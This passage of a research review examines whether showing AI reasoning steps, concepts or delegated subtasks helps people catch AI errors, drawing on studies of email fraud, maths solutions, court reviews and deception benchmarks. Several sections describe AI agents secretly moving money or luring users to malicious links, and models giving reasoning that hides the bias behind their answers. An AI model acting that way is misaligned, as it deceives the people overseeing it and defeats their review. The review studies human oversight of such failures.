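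The 363 participants each judged ten emails, and the model was right about eight of them. Participants were right 76% of the time without AI help, 81% with the model's verdict alone, and 83% with the verdict and its concepts. The difference between the two groups with AI help was not significant overall. When the model was wrong, however, participants who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the verdict (p = .047).

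The published figures imply that both groups overturned about 13% of the model's correct verdicts. People who saw the concepts therefore caught more errors without rejecting noticeably more correct advice, as supporters of visible steps predict. But the evidence is fairly weak, because each person saw only two wrong verdicts, from a pool of six, and the p-value is only just below the usual significance threshold.

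Concepts might expose errors when the partial verdicts on cars did not because concepts are easier to check. Someone reading an email can see whether it asks for a reply, and if the model has missed the request, the reader has a reason to doubt a verdict calculated from that mistake. A car buyer can check whether the specifications suggest a reasonable price only by pricing the car, which is most of the original task.

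The parts also differed in content. Each partial verdict on a car answered the same question as the overall verdict, so two matching answers could look like two votes. The email concepts were observations, and none was a direct claim that the email was fraudulent. A designer who wants to show parts without adding to the pressure to agree might do better to show observations than partial verdicts.

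### Finding the wrong step in a mathematics solution

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of laying out steps that people can check with simple arithmetic. The study gave 125 US undergraduates solutions to school mathematics problems and asked them whether each solution was right and, if not, which step was wrong.

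One problem asks for the area of a bathroom floor that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 tiles long. If a solution converted the 60-inch width to 6 feet, a reader who knows that a foot has 12 inches could spot the mistake without working out the area.

Every participant saw the steps, so the experiment doesn't compare steps with an answer alone. One group read the steps as ordinary text. The other groups saw the same reasoning in one of three interactive displays: highlighted text that appeared one step at a time, lines of simplified code, or a diagram linking each number to the numbers it came from.

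| Display | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong step identified | Seconds per solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Highlighted text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive displays did significantly better than ordinary text on the first two measures. But nine of the ten solutions each person saw were wrong. Someone who marked every solution wrong without reading it would have scored 90%, higher than any group's average, so a display that simply made people more suspicious would also have raised scores.

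The text group's score of 73.5% means it caught between 71% and 82% of the wrong solutions, depending on how its members judged the single correct one. The diagram group caught between 84% and 95%, so it caught more errors than the text group however each group judged the correct solution. The ranges for the other two displays overlap with the range for text.

Correctly identifying the faulty step is better evidence for all three displays, because the solutions had four to seven steps and people who were only generally suspicious wouldn't know which one to choose. The displays seem to have made errors easier to find, much as the highlighted path did in the maze experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues.

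The experiment can't show whether the displays also led people to reject correct work. Each group had about 31 people, and each person saw one correct solution, so a single answer changes a group's false-alarm rate by about three percentage points. If the diagram raised the catch rate by ten points and the AI was right 90% of the time, the benefit would be canceled by a rise of just over one point in the false-alarm rate, which the experiment was far too small to detect.

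The claim that people worked faster is weak because none of the pairwise differences in time was statistically significant. Zhou and colleagues also report the same overall test result (H = 13.12, p = 0.004) for accuracy, for identifying the wrong step and for time, which is probably a copying error.

School mathematics solutions are also short, whereas current reasoning models can write a hundred steps or more, many of which revise earlier ones. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a system that marks suspect steps in these long records and traces which later steps depend on them. Sixteen people tried it and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors, but the study did not include a controlled comparison with plain text.

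One of those people traced a wrong answer about baseball back to a step where the model had described a statistic as uncertain. Later steps repeated the statistic as fact, although the model had found no new evidence for it. The final answer gave no sign of the original doubt, which was visible only in the steps.

The automatic marks could also lead people to reject sound steps. In 13 reasoning records that annotators had checked sentence by sentence, the system found 80% of the wrong steps on average, but only 31% of the steps it marked were wrong. A reviewer who trusted every mark would reject more than two sound steps for each faulty one. Chen and colleagues accept these false alarms because they think a missed error is worse than an extra check. That makes sense if people check the marked steps before rejecting them.

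### Court cases, requirement by requirement

The most encouraging result comes from professional review. A default judgment is a ruling a court can make when a defendant doesn't respond. The Superior Court of Los Angeles sends its staff as many as 30,000 requests for these rulings in debt cases each year, and its research attorneys spend about four minutes on each. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant built with the court for this task.

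The assistant uses GPT-4.1 to check seven legal requirements, most of them divided into smaller questions. One requirement is that the lawsuit begin within four years of the debtor's last payment. The assistant states whether the case meets each requirement and quotes the relevant passage, such as the sentence in the complaint that gives the payment date. The reviewer can open the original page with the passage highlighted, and must then mark the requirement as satisfied or not.

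Sixty-six law students took part after 80 minutes of training. Worledge and colleagues randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant, and they had up to ten minutes for each of 12 cases. (That should have produced 792 reviews, but the results cover 204 in each group, without an explanation for the gap.)

Averaged over the seven requirements, the students were right 88.4% of the time without help and 93.7% with it. With help, they also spent 26% less time on each requirement. The assistant alone was right 92.7% of the time. Human-AI teams rarely do better than both the person and the AI alone. These teams did, but their one-point advantage over the AI was not statistically significant.

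The students caught most of the assistant's errors, though they also accepted some that unassisted students had avoided. Based on the published accuracy figures, the assistant made about 104 errors across 1,428 decisions and students using it made about 90, so they corrected about 14 more errors than they introduced. For example, if they caught 60 of the assistant's errors, they would have accepted the other 44 and overturned about 46 correct recommendations, a false-alarm rate of 3.5%.

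The assistant helped students most when the evidence was scattered through a long file. Their accuracy rose from 78% to 88% on the date of last payment and from 85% to 92% on the debtor's address. They also completed these checks about 30% faster. They could confirm a highlighted date in seconds instead of searching 55 pages for it. The assistant made almost no difference when students checked whether the amount requested matched the original complaint, and on that requirement they did slightly worse than the assistant did alone.

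Small gains on each requirement could add up to a large gain on a whole case. If errors on different requirements were independent, students would have got all seven right in about 63% of cases with the assistant and 42% without it. Errors probably cluster in difficult cases, so the actual difference may be smaller.

Both groups worked through the same list of requirements, and nobody received a single recommendation to grant or refuse the judgment. The experiment therefore tests cited AI advice within a task that was already split, and doesn't show that advice on each requirement is better than one overall verdict.

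The list itself may have been useful. The court had rejected none of 92 sampled requests for failing these requirements, although six had serious defects. Students working without the assistant rejected 8 of the 11 seriously defective cases they reviewed, and students with it rejected 9. But the students had more than twice as much time as court staff and had just finished a training session, and either difference could explain why they were stricter.

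### Letting people change or dispute the parts

Some designs let people correct part of a model's reasoning and see how the answer changes. In a concept bottleneck model, a person can switch a concept on or off, and the model recalculates its prediction. For instance, if the model fails to detect the stripes on a bird's chest, the person can mark them as present, and the model may then predict the right species.

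A fourth group in the email experiment could change the concepts. They mostly changed ones that the model had got wrong, as the designers intended, but they were still right 83% of the time overall, the same as people who could only look at the concepts.

Bogani and colleagues also ran a second experiment, in which 342 people distinguished between two species of sparrow. Most people know less about sparrows than about email, but a concept like "striped chest" is easier to identify than one like "time pressure". From both experiments, the researchers conclude that showing people concepts, and especially letting them change those concepts, can improve on a plain verdict, provided that people find the task difficult, the concepts are easy to identify, and people actually use the controls. This conclusion depends on the sparrow experiment, because the email experiment found no overall advantage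 over a plain verdict.

The last condition makes the benefit hard to interpret, because people who choose to use the controls may be more careful anyway. The sparrow experiment also excluded 209 of its 551 participants, mainly for failing attention checks or repeatedly leaving the browser tab, so its results may describe unusually attentive people.

Doctors don't always use such controls either. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, asked 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten skin images each. The model was right about seven of the ten. It listed features such as "plaque" and "scale", and the participants could adjust each one with a slider. Seven of the 12 used the sliders, making 93 adjustments, of which 14 changed the model's diagnosis.

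Since all 12 saw the features, their results can't show whether the features were better than a plain diagnosis. A second experiment by Furby and colleagues made a similar comparison, with 104 people playing blackjack. Some saw only the model's suggested move, while others also saw what it had recognised, such as the total value of the player's cards. Of the 52 people who could correct these readings, 23 did. About two-thirds of the corrections were to the less accurate of two models, which suggests that people intervened more when there was more to fix.

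Overall, Furby and colleagues found that the concepts brought people's decisions closer to the model's without significantly improving accuracy. The concepts seem to have done more to make the model's advice persuasive than to expose its errors. They also found that people needed to interact with the model several times to understand how it reached its decisions, and that the trust they gained was sometimes misplaced.

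Other clinical research suggests that the value of the parts depends on who uses them. Mishra and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Tschandl and colleagues of skin-cancer images, in which more detailed AI outputs helped less experienced people most. They also cite research by Yildirim and colleagues in which clinicians accepted an AI's findings from an image more readily than its synthesis of those findings. This shows that clinicians want evidence they can weigh for themselves, but it doesn't show that they would notice a wrong finding.

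People can also discuss each part of a decision with the AI. *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested a system that predicts an applicant's chance of admission to a graduate programme. The person first gives an opinion on each aspect of the application, such as academic record or research ability, and estimates how much it raises or lowers the applicant's chances. The system then compares these assessments with its own and discusses the differences with the person. Both can revise their assessments before the person decides.

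When an AI gives a single recommendation, people can only accept or reject the whole thing. But someone might agree with the AI about an applicant's grades and still think it has undervalued the applicant's research experience. Splitting the decision into visible steps addresses this problem.

In an exploratory experiment, the system improved accuracy and appropriate reliance compared with an AI that explained its recommendations in the usual way. Ma and colleagues deliberately included cases where people and the AI were each right only about 50 to 55% of the time. Following the AI more often on those cases would hardly have improved accuracy, so persuasion alone is a less likely explanation than it was for the cars.

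However, the design changed several things at once. People gave their own opinions first, judged separate aspects, and talked to an AI that could change its advice. Any of these could have produced the improvement. For example, if the AI's revised advice was better, people could have become more accurate without getting better at spotting its errors. A fairer test of splitting would include another group that had the same kind of conversation about the application as a whole.

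### Why the results differ

People tended to catch more errors when they could compare a part with something in front of them, such as the text of an email, the numbers in a mathematics problem or a highlighted passage in a court file. Links to sources helped in a similar way in Kim and colleagues' experiment. But these tasks differ in many ways, and none of the experiments in this section varied only how easy the parts were to check. A direct test could show all participants the same parts but give only half of the participants the evidence.

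Being able to check a step doesn't help people who don't check it. One remedy is to require an answer to every step, but this increased false alarms in He and colleagues' fact-checking experiment. The law students also had to answer every step, with better results. One likely reason is that the assistant showed them the relevant passage, while the fact-checkers had to find it themselves in three documents.

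The AI's error rate also affects how well people need to distinguish wrong advice from correct advice. The table shows the ratio of catch rate to false-alarm rate for the groups that saw the parts in each experiment, alongside the minimum ratio from the earlier model.

| Task | AI right | Ratio needed to improve on the AI | Ratio achieved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics solutions | 10% | 0.1 | Unknown |
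| Fact-checking, steps shown | 70% | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Used cars, parts shown | 75% | 3 | 1.4 |
| Emails, concepts shown | 80% | 4 | About 5 |
| Court requirements | 93% | About 13 | Roughly 16 |

The figure for the court cases is an estimate from the rounded accuracy scores, and it assumes that the students caught at least half of the assistant's errors. The mathematics task is so easy to pass that rejecting everything would be enough, so its results are weak evidence of how the displays would work with a reliable AI.

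Error rates may also affect how carefully people check the AI's work. In the mathematics experiment, participants who kept finding mistakes had good reason to look for more in the next solution. The law students encountered about one error in every 14 recommendations, and they used the assistant for only a few hours. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study at the court, which could show whether staff keep opening the highlighted pages after weeks of seeing few errors.

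## Giving people only the steps on which the AI is unsure

The law students reviewing default judgments had to mark every requirement, although the assistant was wrong about only one in 14. Subtask delegation is meant to save that effort by asking people only about the steps on which the AI has low confidence. This works if those are the steps the AI gets wrong, and if people do better than the AI on them. In two experiments from 2026, neither condition held reliably.

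### People and AI make different mistakes

The best argument for delegation is that people and AI systems often fail on different questions. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, compared them on 3,957 questions from eight datasets, such as whether a household robot should carry out a request. Committees of three people got 62.5% right, and the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 65.3% right. But on 12.7% of the questions, the committee was right and Sonnet was wrong. Anyone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78.0%.

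On seven of the eight datasets, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than a second AI model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, did. Sonnet's errors also overlapped more with Gemini's than with people's.

Jain and colleagues used such differences to improve accuracy. They ran their AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of runs that gave the most common verdict. When more than 62% of the runs agreed, they kept the AI's verdict. For the other 280 of the 1,918 sentences, they used a majority vote of people working without AI help. On those 280 sentences, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Overall accuracy rose from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%.

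The gain from sending cases to people is:

Gain = share of cases sent × (people's accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them)

Here that is 14.6% × 10.8 points, or about 1.6 points. A system that is rarely unsure can't gain much this way, even if people are much better on the cases it sends them.

When people also saw the AI's search results and evidence, but not its verdict, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Some of the extra gain may come from practice, because Jain and colleagues collected the unassisted answers earlier, when people had done less fact-checking. They also chose the 62% threshold after seeing which values worked best on the same sentences. Still, a range of thresholds beat the AI alone, and sending the same low-confidence sentences to unassisted people gave 90.3% in a later round.

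### From whole questions to single steps

Jain and colleagues sent people whole sentences to judge, and delegation applies the same idea to the steps within a question. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested the version described earlier, in which GPT-5-mini passes people the subtasks that it answers with confidence below 0.8. Participants must respond to these subtasks, which appear in orange, and can leave the rest, which have a green badge, alone.

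The earlier three-step example shows what this could achieve. The AI gets 90% of steps right, and therefore 72.9% of whole answers. Suppose that it sends a fifth of its steps to a person, that it would have got only 60% of those right, and that the person gets 80% of them right. Then:

Step accuracy = 0.9 + 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.94

and 83.1% of whole answers are right. The careful reviewer in the earlier table did about as well (83.6%), but had to check every step.

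If the AI's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, 90% of the steps it sends are already right. A person who gets 80% of them right therefore lowers step accuracy to 88%, and only 68.1% of whole answers are right. Even a person who never made a mistake could correct only two of every ten wrong steps, because the AI would not send them the other eight.

### Results on the AI's least confident answers

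The researchers tested delegation on 191 questions about which GPT-5-mini was especially unsure. They chose the 10% of questions it was least confident about in most datasets, and the 20% it was least confident about in BIG-Bench, a collection of reasoning puzzles. They used 69 of the questions to tune their methods and the other 122 to compare the methods. On average, GPT-5-mini split a question into 8.86 subtasks and sent 20% of the subtasks to people.

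The participants were crowdworkers who could search the web. The table gives the number of questions answered correctly by majority vote. The last column also includes a few questions from pilot rounds.

| Dataset | Questions | People alone | AI alone | Delegation | Subtasks sent to people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FACTS Search (chains of facts) | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 48.6% |
| QuALITY (long stories) | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 0.5% |
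| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 32.6% |
| BIG-Bench (puzzles) | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 | 23.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 21.2% |
| Three deception datasets | 17 | 9 | 14 | 0 | 5.4% |
| All | 122 | 43 | 46 | 36 | 20.0% |

Delegation was right 29.5% of the time, compared with 35.2% for people alone and 37.7% for the AI alone. It fell behind only because it did badly on the deception questions. On the other 105 questions, delegation was right 34.3% of the time, slightly more often than people (32.4%) or the AI (30.5%).

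The results on FACTS Search come closest to what supporters of delegation hope for. A question might ask for a politician who took up a post in the same year as two other events, so each fact needs a separate search. GPT-5-mini sent about half of these subtasks to people, and delegation beat people alone by ten percentage points and the AI alone by 25. But the gain over people alone amounts to two questions out of 20.

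Delegation explains little of the 25-point gain over people on QuALITY. GPT-5-mini sent people about one subtask in 200 and answered the rest itself, so the result matched the AI's own score, as expected. A simple explanation for the gain is that the AI was already better than people at these questions. The researchers suggest a more complicated one, that the list of subtasks focused people's attention on the relevant passages.

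The 18-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam comes from two questions, one about a note in a Scarlatti sonata and one about textiles. Another group of participants, who saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to the question without it being split into steps, also got two right.

On GPQA Diamond, delegation did 41.7 points worse than people alone. Most of these questions required considering several pieces of expert knowledge together, such as the possible structures of a molecule and its measured spectrum. The size of the loss is uncertain because the correct answer was always the first option. People who tended to pick the first option would have scored well without knowing any chemistry, and this habit would have helped less under delegation, where GPT-5-mini wrote the final answer.

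Even where the AI was least sure, people working alone were no more accurate than it was. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking task, by contrast, people were clearly more accurate than the AI on the low-confidence sentences. The results may differ because many of the questions here were too hard for crowdworkers, and specialists might have done better.

People who saw two possible answers to the undivided question scored 38.5%, well above the 29.5% scored with delegation. Most of that advantage came from questions the AI had answered correctly. On the questions it got wrong, individual participants were right 24.6% of the time with the two answers, 20.5% with delegation and 19.3% without help. Neither method differed significantly from working alone on those questions.

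The researchers concluded that delegation carries a lower risk of over-reliance because participants answered the subtasks without seeing the model's answers. But they also say the screen displayed the AI's answer to every subtask, and the caption to their screenshot matches that description. If the description is correct, as it probably is, hidden answers can't explain the result.

The evidence for low over-reliance is also weak. Delegation didn't raise accuracy on the 46 questions that the AI got right, as it should have if people had relied on the AI. But 14 of those questions were about deception, where delegation never gave a correct answer, and this could have hidden a tendency to follow the AI on the other 32.

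### How the question about deception disappeared

In the three deception datasets, participants read a conversation or a record of an AI agent's work and decided whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. In Hidden Agenda, an AI tutor may be trying to get the user to do something unsafe. In SHADE-Arena, an agent may be carrying out a harmful task alongside its official one. In Web of Lies, an assistant may be defending a false answer to a factual question.

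One Hidden Agenda tutor talked about gardening while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided this conversation into ten subtasks on topics such as removing weeds, choosing groundcover plants and keeping cats away. None involved checking whether the tutor was doing anything suspicious. In a SHADE-Arena case, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. GPT-5-mini produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and checking payments, answered all of them confidently and sent none to a person.

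The list of subtasks for a Web of Lies conversation was better because it included checking the false claim. But the two subtasks people received were about sources and alternative motives, not directly about deception.

A confidence score for each subtask can't reveal this kind of failure. GPT-5-mini could be right about groundcover plants, and justifiably confident, even if nobody had considered whether they were relevant. Sending more of the gardening subtasks to people wouldn't have helped, because a participant would have had to notice that the list was irrelevant, and the process included no subtask where they could say so.

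About a third of the transcripts in these datasets were labeled "not deceptive." A system that missed the deception and always answered "no" would therefore probably get some of the 17 questions right. All 17 final answers were wrong, which suggests that many of them didn't address the yes-or-no question.

The researchers propose telling the model to write subtasks that evaluate the assistant's behaviour, such as checking whether each part of the conversation fits its stated goal. They also suggest showing people the full conversation with suspicious passages highlighted, which would keep the context that a list of subtasks removes.

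### A larger test with a revised method

Shi and colleagues tested a new version, called iterative subtask delegation, using Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini first states the overall objective and must explain why each subtask matters to it. It answers each subtask several times and uses the share of matching answers as its confidence. High-confidence answers are already filled in for the person, who can edit them and must answer the rest. Gemini can then split any unresolved subtasks further or write a final answer for the person to review.

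The complete failure on deception did not recur. On SHADE-Arena, individual participants were right 68.6% of the time with delegation and 56.0% without it, while Gemini alone was right 71.7% of the time. On Liars' Bench, a set of AI responses that may be deceptive, participants were right 47.9% of the time with delegation and 45.8% without it, while Gemini alone was right 42.6% of the time. Keeping the objective in view probably helped, but the model and the final review had also changed. The Liars' Bench result isn't much of a success, since random guessing would be right about half the time.

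The SHADE-Arena scores should also be interpreted cautiously because the labels record only whether the agent completed its harmful task, so an agent that tried and failed counts as innocent. Shi and colleagues found one transcript where participants who called the agent suspicious seemed to have been marked wrong for this reason.

The full experiment used 35,613 judgements from 416 people. Across all 3,957 questions, committee accuracy was 62.5% without help and 64.5% with delegation. Committee accuracy rose by 11.5 points on the questions that Gemini got right when working alone, but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on those that Gemini got wrong.

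For every 1,000 questions, the published figures imply roughly these results:

| Gemini working alone | Questions | Committee's answers | Without help | With delegation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | 366 | Right | 132 | 80 |
| Right | 634 | Wrong | 142 | 69 |

People using delegation made 73 fewer mistakes on questions that Gemini could answer, but corrected 52 fewer of its errors. In the terms used earlier, the catch rate and the false-alarm rate both fell, which is the pattern expected if steps mainly persuade people. (The participants didn't see Gemini's standalone answer, so a "catch" here means being right where Gemini working alone was wrong.)

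Whether this is a good trade-off depends on which errors matter. Rejecting a safe plan is usually just annoying, while approving a dangerous one could hurt someone. Shi and colleagues asked committees whether a robot should carry out detailed plans. When the plans were unsafe, committees were right 89.7% of the time without help and 84.9% with delegation, but delegation made them more accurate about safe plans.

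The loss of corrections also limits how much any later check could improve accuracy. Someone who always knew whether to believe the people or Gemini would be right 76.6% of the time with unassisted committees, but only about 71% of the time with committees using delegation.

Splitting the task may not have caused this. Shi and colleagues also showed people up to three possible answers from Sonnet, without dividing the question. Committees then correctly answered 20.6% of the questions that Sonnet missed, compared with 36.7% without help. Because the two kinds of help used different models, the experiment can't show whether delegation leaves people better able to correct a model's errors than undivided advice does.

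### Why people followed the AI

Nearly a third of the questions come from CulturalBench, which tests knowledge of different cultures. On these, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left nothing for the person to answer. People were therefore mostly reviewing the AI's work, much as in an ordinary multi-step workflow, although the method was meant to draw on their own knowledge.

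Some of the subtasks also led people towards the AI's answer. In one case, people had to say which of two AI replies a user had preferred. The user was worried that writing for streaming services had changed the art. All three unassisted participants correctly chose the reply that engaged with the specific point. Gemini's first subtask asked which reply gave more empathetic validation, and the second repeated the original question by asking which was better overall. Both came with the AI's answer filled in, which was the other reply. All three participants who saw the subtasks wrongly chose that reply.

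Delegation could also mislead people when the AI's own final answer was right. One question asked for a Danish film director born exactly 60 years after a certain Danish film producer and 24 years after a certain singer. Working alone, Gemini correctly answered Nicolas Winding Refn, but people using delegation saw subtasks instead of this answer. In one participant's list, the AI confidently named a producer born in 1909, which implied a director born in 1969, and the participant chose Thomas Vinterberg. The other two participants started from different facts and reached two other wrong directors.

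Gemini could search the web when it answered such questions alone, but not when it filled in the subtasks. On the FACTS test questions, committees were right 80.4% of the time without help and 76.7% with delegation. The GPT-5-mini experiment had found its most convincing gain on this dataset, but it used only the questions on which the AI was least sure.

### How far to trust the comparison

Shi and colleagues compared separate groups of people, and their records don't show that they assigned people to the groups at random, so the comparison is observational. The groups also differed in size. For the robot questions, 11 people gave all the unassisted answers and 43 gave the answers with delegation, so a few unusually careful people could have affected the results.

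Differences between the participants in each group could easily explain a two-point rise in overall accuracy. They are less likely to explain how accuracy changed on the questions Gemini got right and on those it got wrong. A more careful or knowledgeable group should do better on both, but the delegation group did better on one and much worse on the other.

Shi and colleagues found two problems in their own data that show how fragile small differences can be. On FACTS, extra answers from an earlier collection had enlarged the unassisted committees, which made their votes more accurate. On CulturalBench, software had discarded 25.8% of the unassisted answers because of their formatting, but almost none of the answers given with delegation. This imbalance accounted for most of delegation's apparent advantage on that dataset. The published results correct both problems.

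The three studies also aren't independent of each other. Rishub Jain led or co-led all of them, and Shi and colleagues adapted their method from the GPT-5-mini experiment.

### When the AI is confidently wrong

Delegation can correct a wrong step only if the AI is unsure of it, and the GPT-5-mini experiment shows how often the AI is not unsure of its wrong steps. The researchers first adjusted the AI's confidence scores to match its accuracy more closely. They then compared the scores with who had answered correctly on 952 test questions from the same eight datasets.

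| Who was right | Questions | Average AI confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 390 | 0.81 |
| Only the AI | 266 | 0.77 |
| Only the people | 85 | 0.65 |
| Neither | 211 | 0.52 |

The AI was least confident on the questions that neither it nor people got right, so sending people its low-confidence questions often achieved nothing. The useful questions to send were the 85 that only people got right, but the AI was fairly confident about most of them. The researchers' best rule for choosing between whole answers sent people only nine of the 85. It raised accuracy from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%, while perfect choices would have reached 77.8%. Even the best threshold chosen with hindsight reached only 69.5%.

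Making an AI's confidence more realistic isn't enough if its scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Suppose an AI reports 95% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time. Replacing each 95% with 60% makes its confidence accurate on average, but every answer still has the same score, so no threshold can separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

Delegation depends on correct answers getting higher confidence scores than wrong ones. Given one correct and one wrong answer picked at random, a perfect confidence measure always scores the correct one higher, and a useless measure does so half of the time. On a mix of all the datasets, the best measure for GPT-5-mini scored the correct answer higher 81% of the time. On the deception questions, all 39 measures the researchers tried did so about 50% of the time, so the model was as confident when it missed a deception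 as when it caught one.

Asking the model the same question repeatedly doesn't solve this, because it can make the same mistake every time. On plans that were unsafe for a robot to carry out, Shi and colleagues found 39 cases where people were right but Sonnet gave the same wrong decision all five times. Their rule kept the AI's answer in every one of these cases. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and source of human answers, even the best rule for each combination scored on average 0.3 points below using only the people's answers or only the AI's, whichever were more accurate on that dataset.

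Another approach is to assign questions to people or the AI by type. In the GPT-5-mini experiment, people were better at noticing an AI tutor's attempts to obtain a researcher's email address, while the AI was better at noticing suspicious links. Shi and colleagues wrote rules based on patterns like these and had a language model apply them to their own questions. This did about one point worse than using the AI for everything, though a difference that small could be due to chance. The patterns from the first set of questions apparently didn't carry over to the second.

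A separately trained estimator looks more promising. Shi and colleagues trained one to read a small model's reasoning and predict whether its answer was right. On SHADE-Arena and Web of Lies, the estimator ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 73% of the time, compared with 62% when answers were ranked by how often the model repeated them. So the reasoning can contain signs of an error that the model's own confidence doesn't reflect. But using the estimator to choose between people and the AI didn't consistently beat relying on the better of the two alone.

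Designers could also send people a random sample of the steps on which the AI is confident. In the favourable version of the three-step example, 2.5% of those steps are wrong, so a person would see about 40 of them for every error. This would be an inefficient way to correct answers, but it would let designers estimate how often the AI is wrong when it is confident.

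## Are the steps shown the right ones, and did they produce the answer?

A reviewer can judge every displayed step correctly and still approve a wrong answer. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked a model, for example, whether The Shins formed before Paramore. The model asked when each band formed, answered 1996 and 2004, and concluded that The Shins came first.

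Dividing the question badly would undermine the final answer even if every sub-answer were true. For example, the sub-questions could have been about when each band released its first album, which doesn't establish when either one formed. Combining the sub-answers badly would also undermine it, for example by comparing the right dates the wrong way round. A reviewer can notice a bad division by comparing the sub-questions with the original question, and a bad combination by redoing the comparison of dates.

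Steps that didn't determine the answer are harder to notice. Suppose an AI predicts that a student will drop out and lists a late tuition payment and falling grades as reasons. Both are true, but the AI based its prediction on the parents' occupations. A reviewer would see the same screen if the payment and grades had determined it. As Radhakrishnan and colleagues recount, Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that language models wrote reasoning to justify answers biased against certain demographic groups, without mentioning the bias.

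### Incomplete or badly phrased lists

How often AI systems divide a question badly depends heavily on the question. Faulty lists of steps accounted for a much larger share of ProgramFC's errors on claims needing four links of reasoning than on claims needing two. On an easier task, the language model Llama 3 70B split long lists of words into shorter ones correctly at least 94% of the time, and usually every time (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues, 2025, *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*).

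Radhakrishnan and colleagues describe their model's sub-questions as generally sensible, but some could not be understood without the original question. When such a sub-question went unanswered, the model sometimes repeated it without fixing the problem. In other cases, the sub-answers supported more than one multiple-choice option, and the model selected one without giving a reason.

No one appears to have removed a necessary step from an AI's list and counted how many reviewers notice. The study by He and colleagues kept only claims with correct steps. The people who received subtasks about gardening had no way to object. Ought's judges often missed gaps in the evidence, and they saw only one step at a time.

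People also differ in whether they look at the plan. Chen and colleagues surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models before building ReasonDiag. One wrote that they first consider whether the model's plan is reasonable, while others went straight to key assumptions and results, or looked for places where the model repeated itself. Researchers could easily run a direct test by taking claims like the one about the trade agreement, deleting the false sub-fact from some of the lists, and seeing how many people approve the claim.

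### Correct parts that combine badly

Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues measured separately how well a model divides a problem, solves the parts and combines the results. The model had to pick out the letter at a given position in every word of a list and join the letters. It split the list into shorter lists, solved each one and merged the results. The table shows how often each stage succeeded when the model's instructions contained only examples from other tasks.

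| Words in the list | Divided correctly | Short lists solved | Merged correctly | Whole answer right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 100% | 93% | 99% | 85% |
| 50 | 100% | 92% | 93% | 42% |
| 90 | 100% | 90% | 81% | 11% |

The last column falls so fast because the system called the model about 26 times for each 90-word list, and one uncorrected mistake was enough to make the answer wrong. This is a toy task with an old model, so the percentages don't carry over to hospitals or courts. But the merging column matters in any setting, because a reviewer who fixed every short list would still get wrong answers from bad merges.

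The earlier model of step review assumed a correct list of steps and a correct combination. If the AI divides the question correctly with probability D and combines the answers correctly with probability M, then:

Final accuracy = D × M × (step accuracy)^k

Even a reviewer who corrects every wrong step can't push accuracy above D × M. Suppose both are 95%. The careful step reviewer in the earlier example then gets 75.4% of answers right instead of 83.6%. The whole-answer reviewer, who can catch these faults along with the others, gets 76.2%. Two fairly small error rates are enough to wipe out the advantage of reviewing steps. (This is somewhat pessimistic, since a badly divided yes-or-no question will sometimes get the right answer by luck. It also assumes that the whole-answer reviewer catches bad divisions as often as other errors, which may be too generous.)

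Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues prove a similar formula for when splitting helps the AI itself. D × M must be higher than the AI's chance of solving the whole problem directly, and each part must be easier than the whole. In their experiments, splitting didn't help on short lists, where the model was already good at the full task.

Steps can also fail when one depends on another's result. In a second task, the model had to replace each word in a list with its length and then reverse the list, so the second step needed the result of the first. The model was supposed to mark where that result belonged. When it marked this incorrectly, the next step could be an instruction to reverse the following list, with no list attached.

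The system could often recover from this because the model saw the original problem again when it merged the results, and its instructions allowed it to fix mistakes. In practice, it solved the whole problem from scratch. That helps accuracy but makes the answer harder to review, because it no longer depends on the steps shown.

### Answers computed from the steps

ProgramFC computes its final verdict from the step verdicts it displays, using a fixed rule, and a concept bottleneck model works the same way. If the list of steps is complete and the rule and every step are right, the answer must be right, so checking the steps is a way of checking the answer.

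This guarantee covers only the steps, not the model's reasoning within each one. ProgramFC doesn't show why the model marked a sub-fact True, and the model could have relied on its training instead of the documents. The reviewer can still check whether that verdict is correct, which is usually what matters.

When a chatbot writes out its reasoning and then answers, the reasoning is part of the model's input, but nothing guarantees that the answer follows from it. A reviewer could confirm every sentence and still accept a wrong answer that came from something else, which lowers the catch rate. The reviewer could also find a mistake in the reasoning and reject a correct answer that never depended on it, raising the false-alarm rate.

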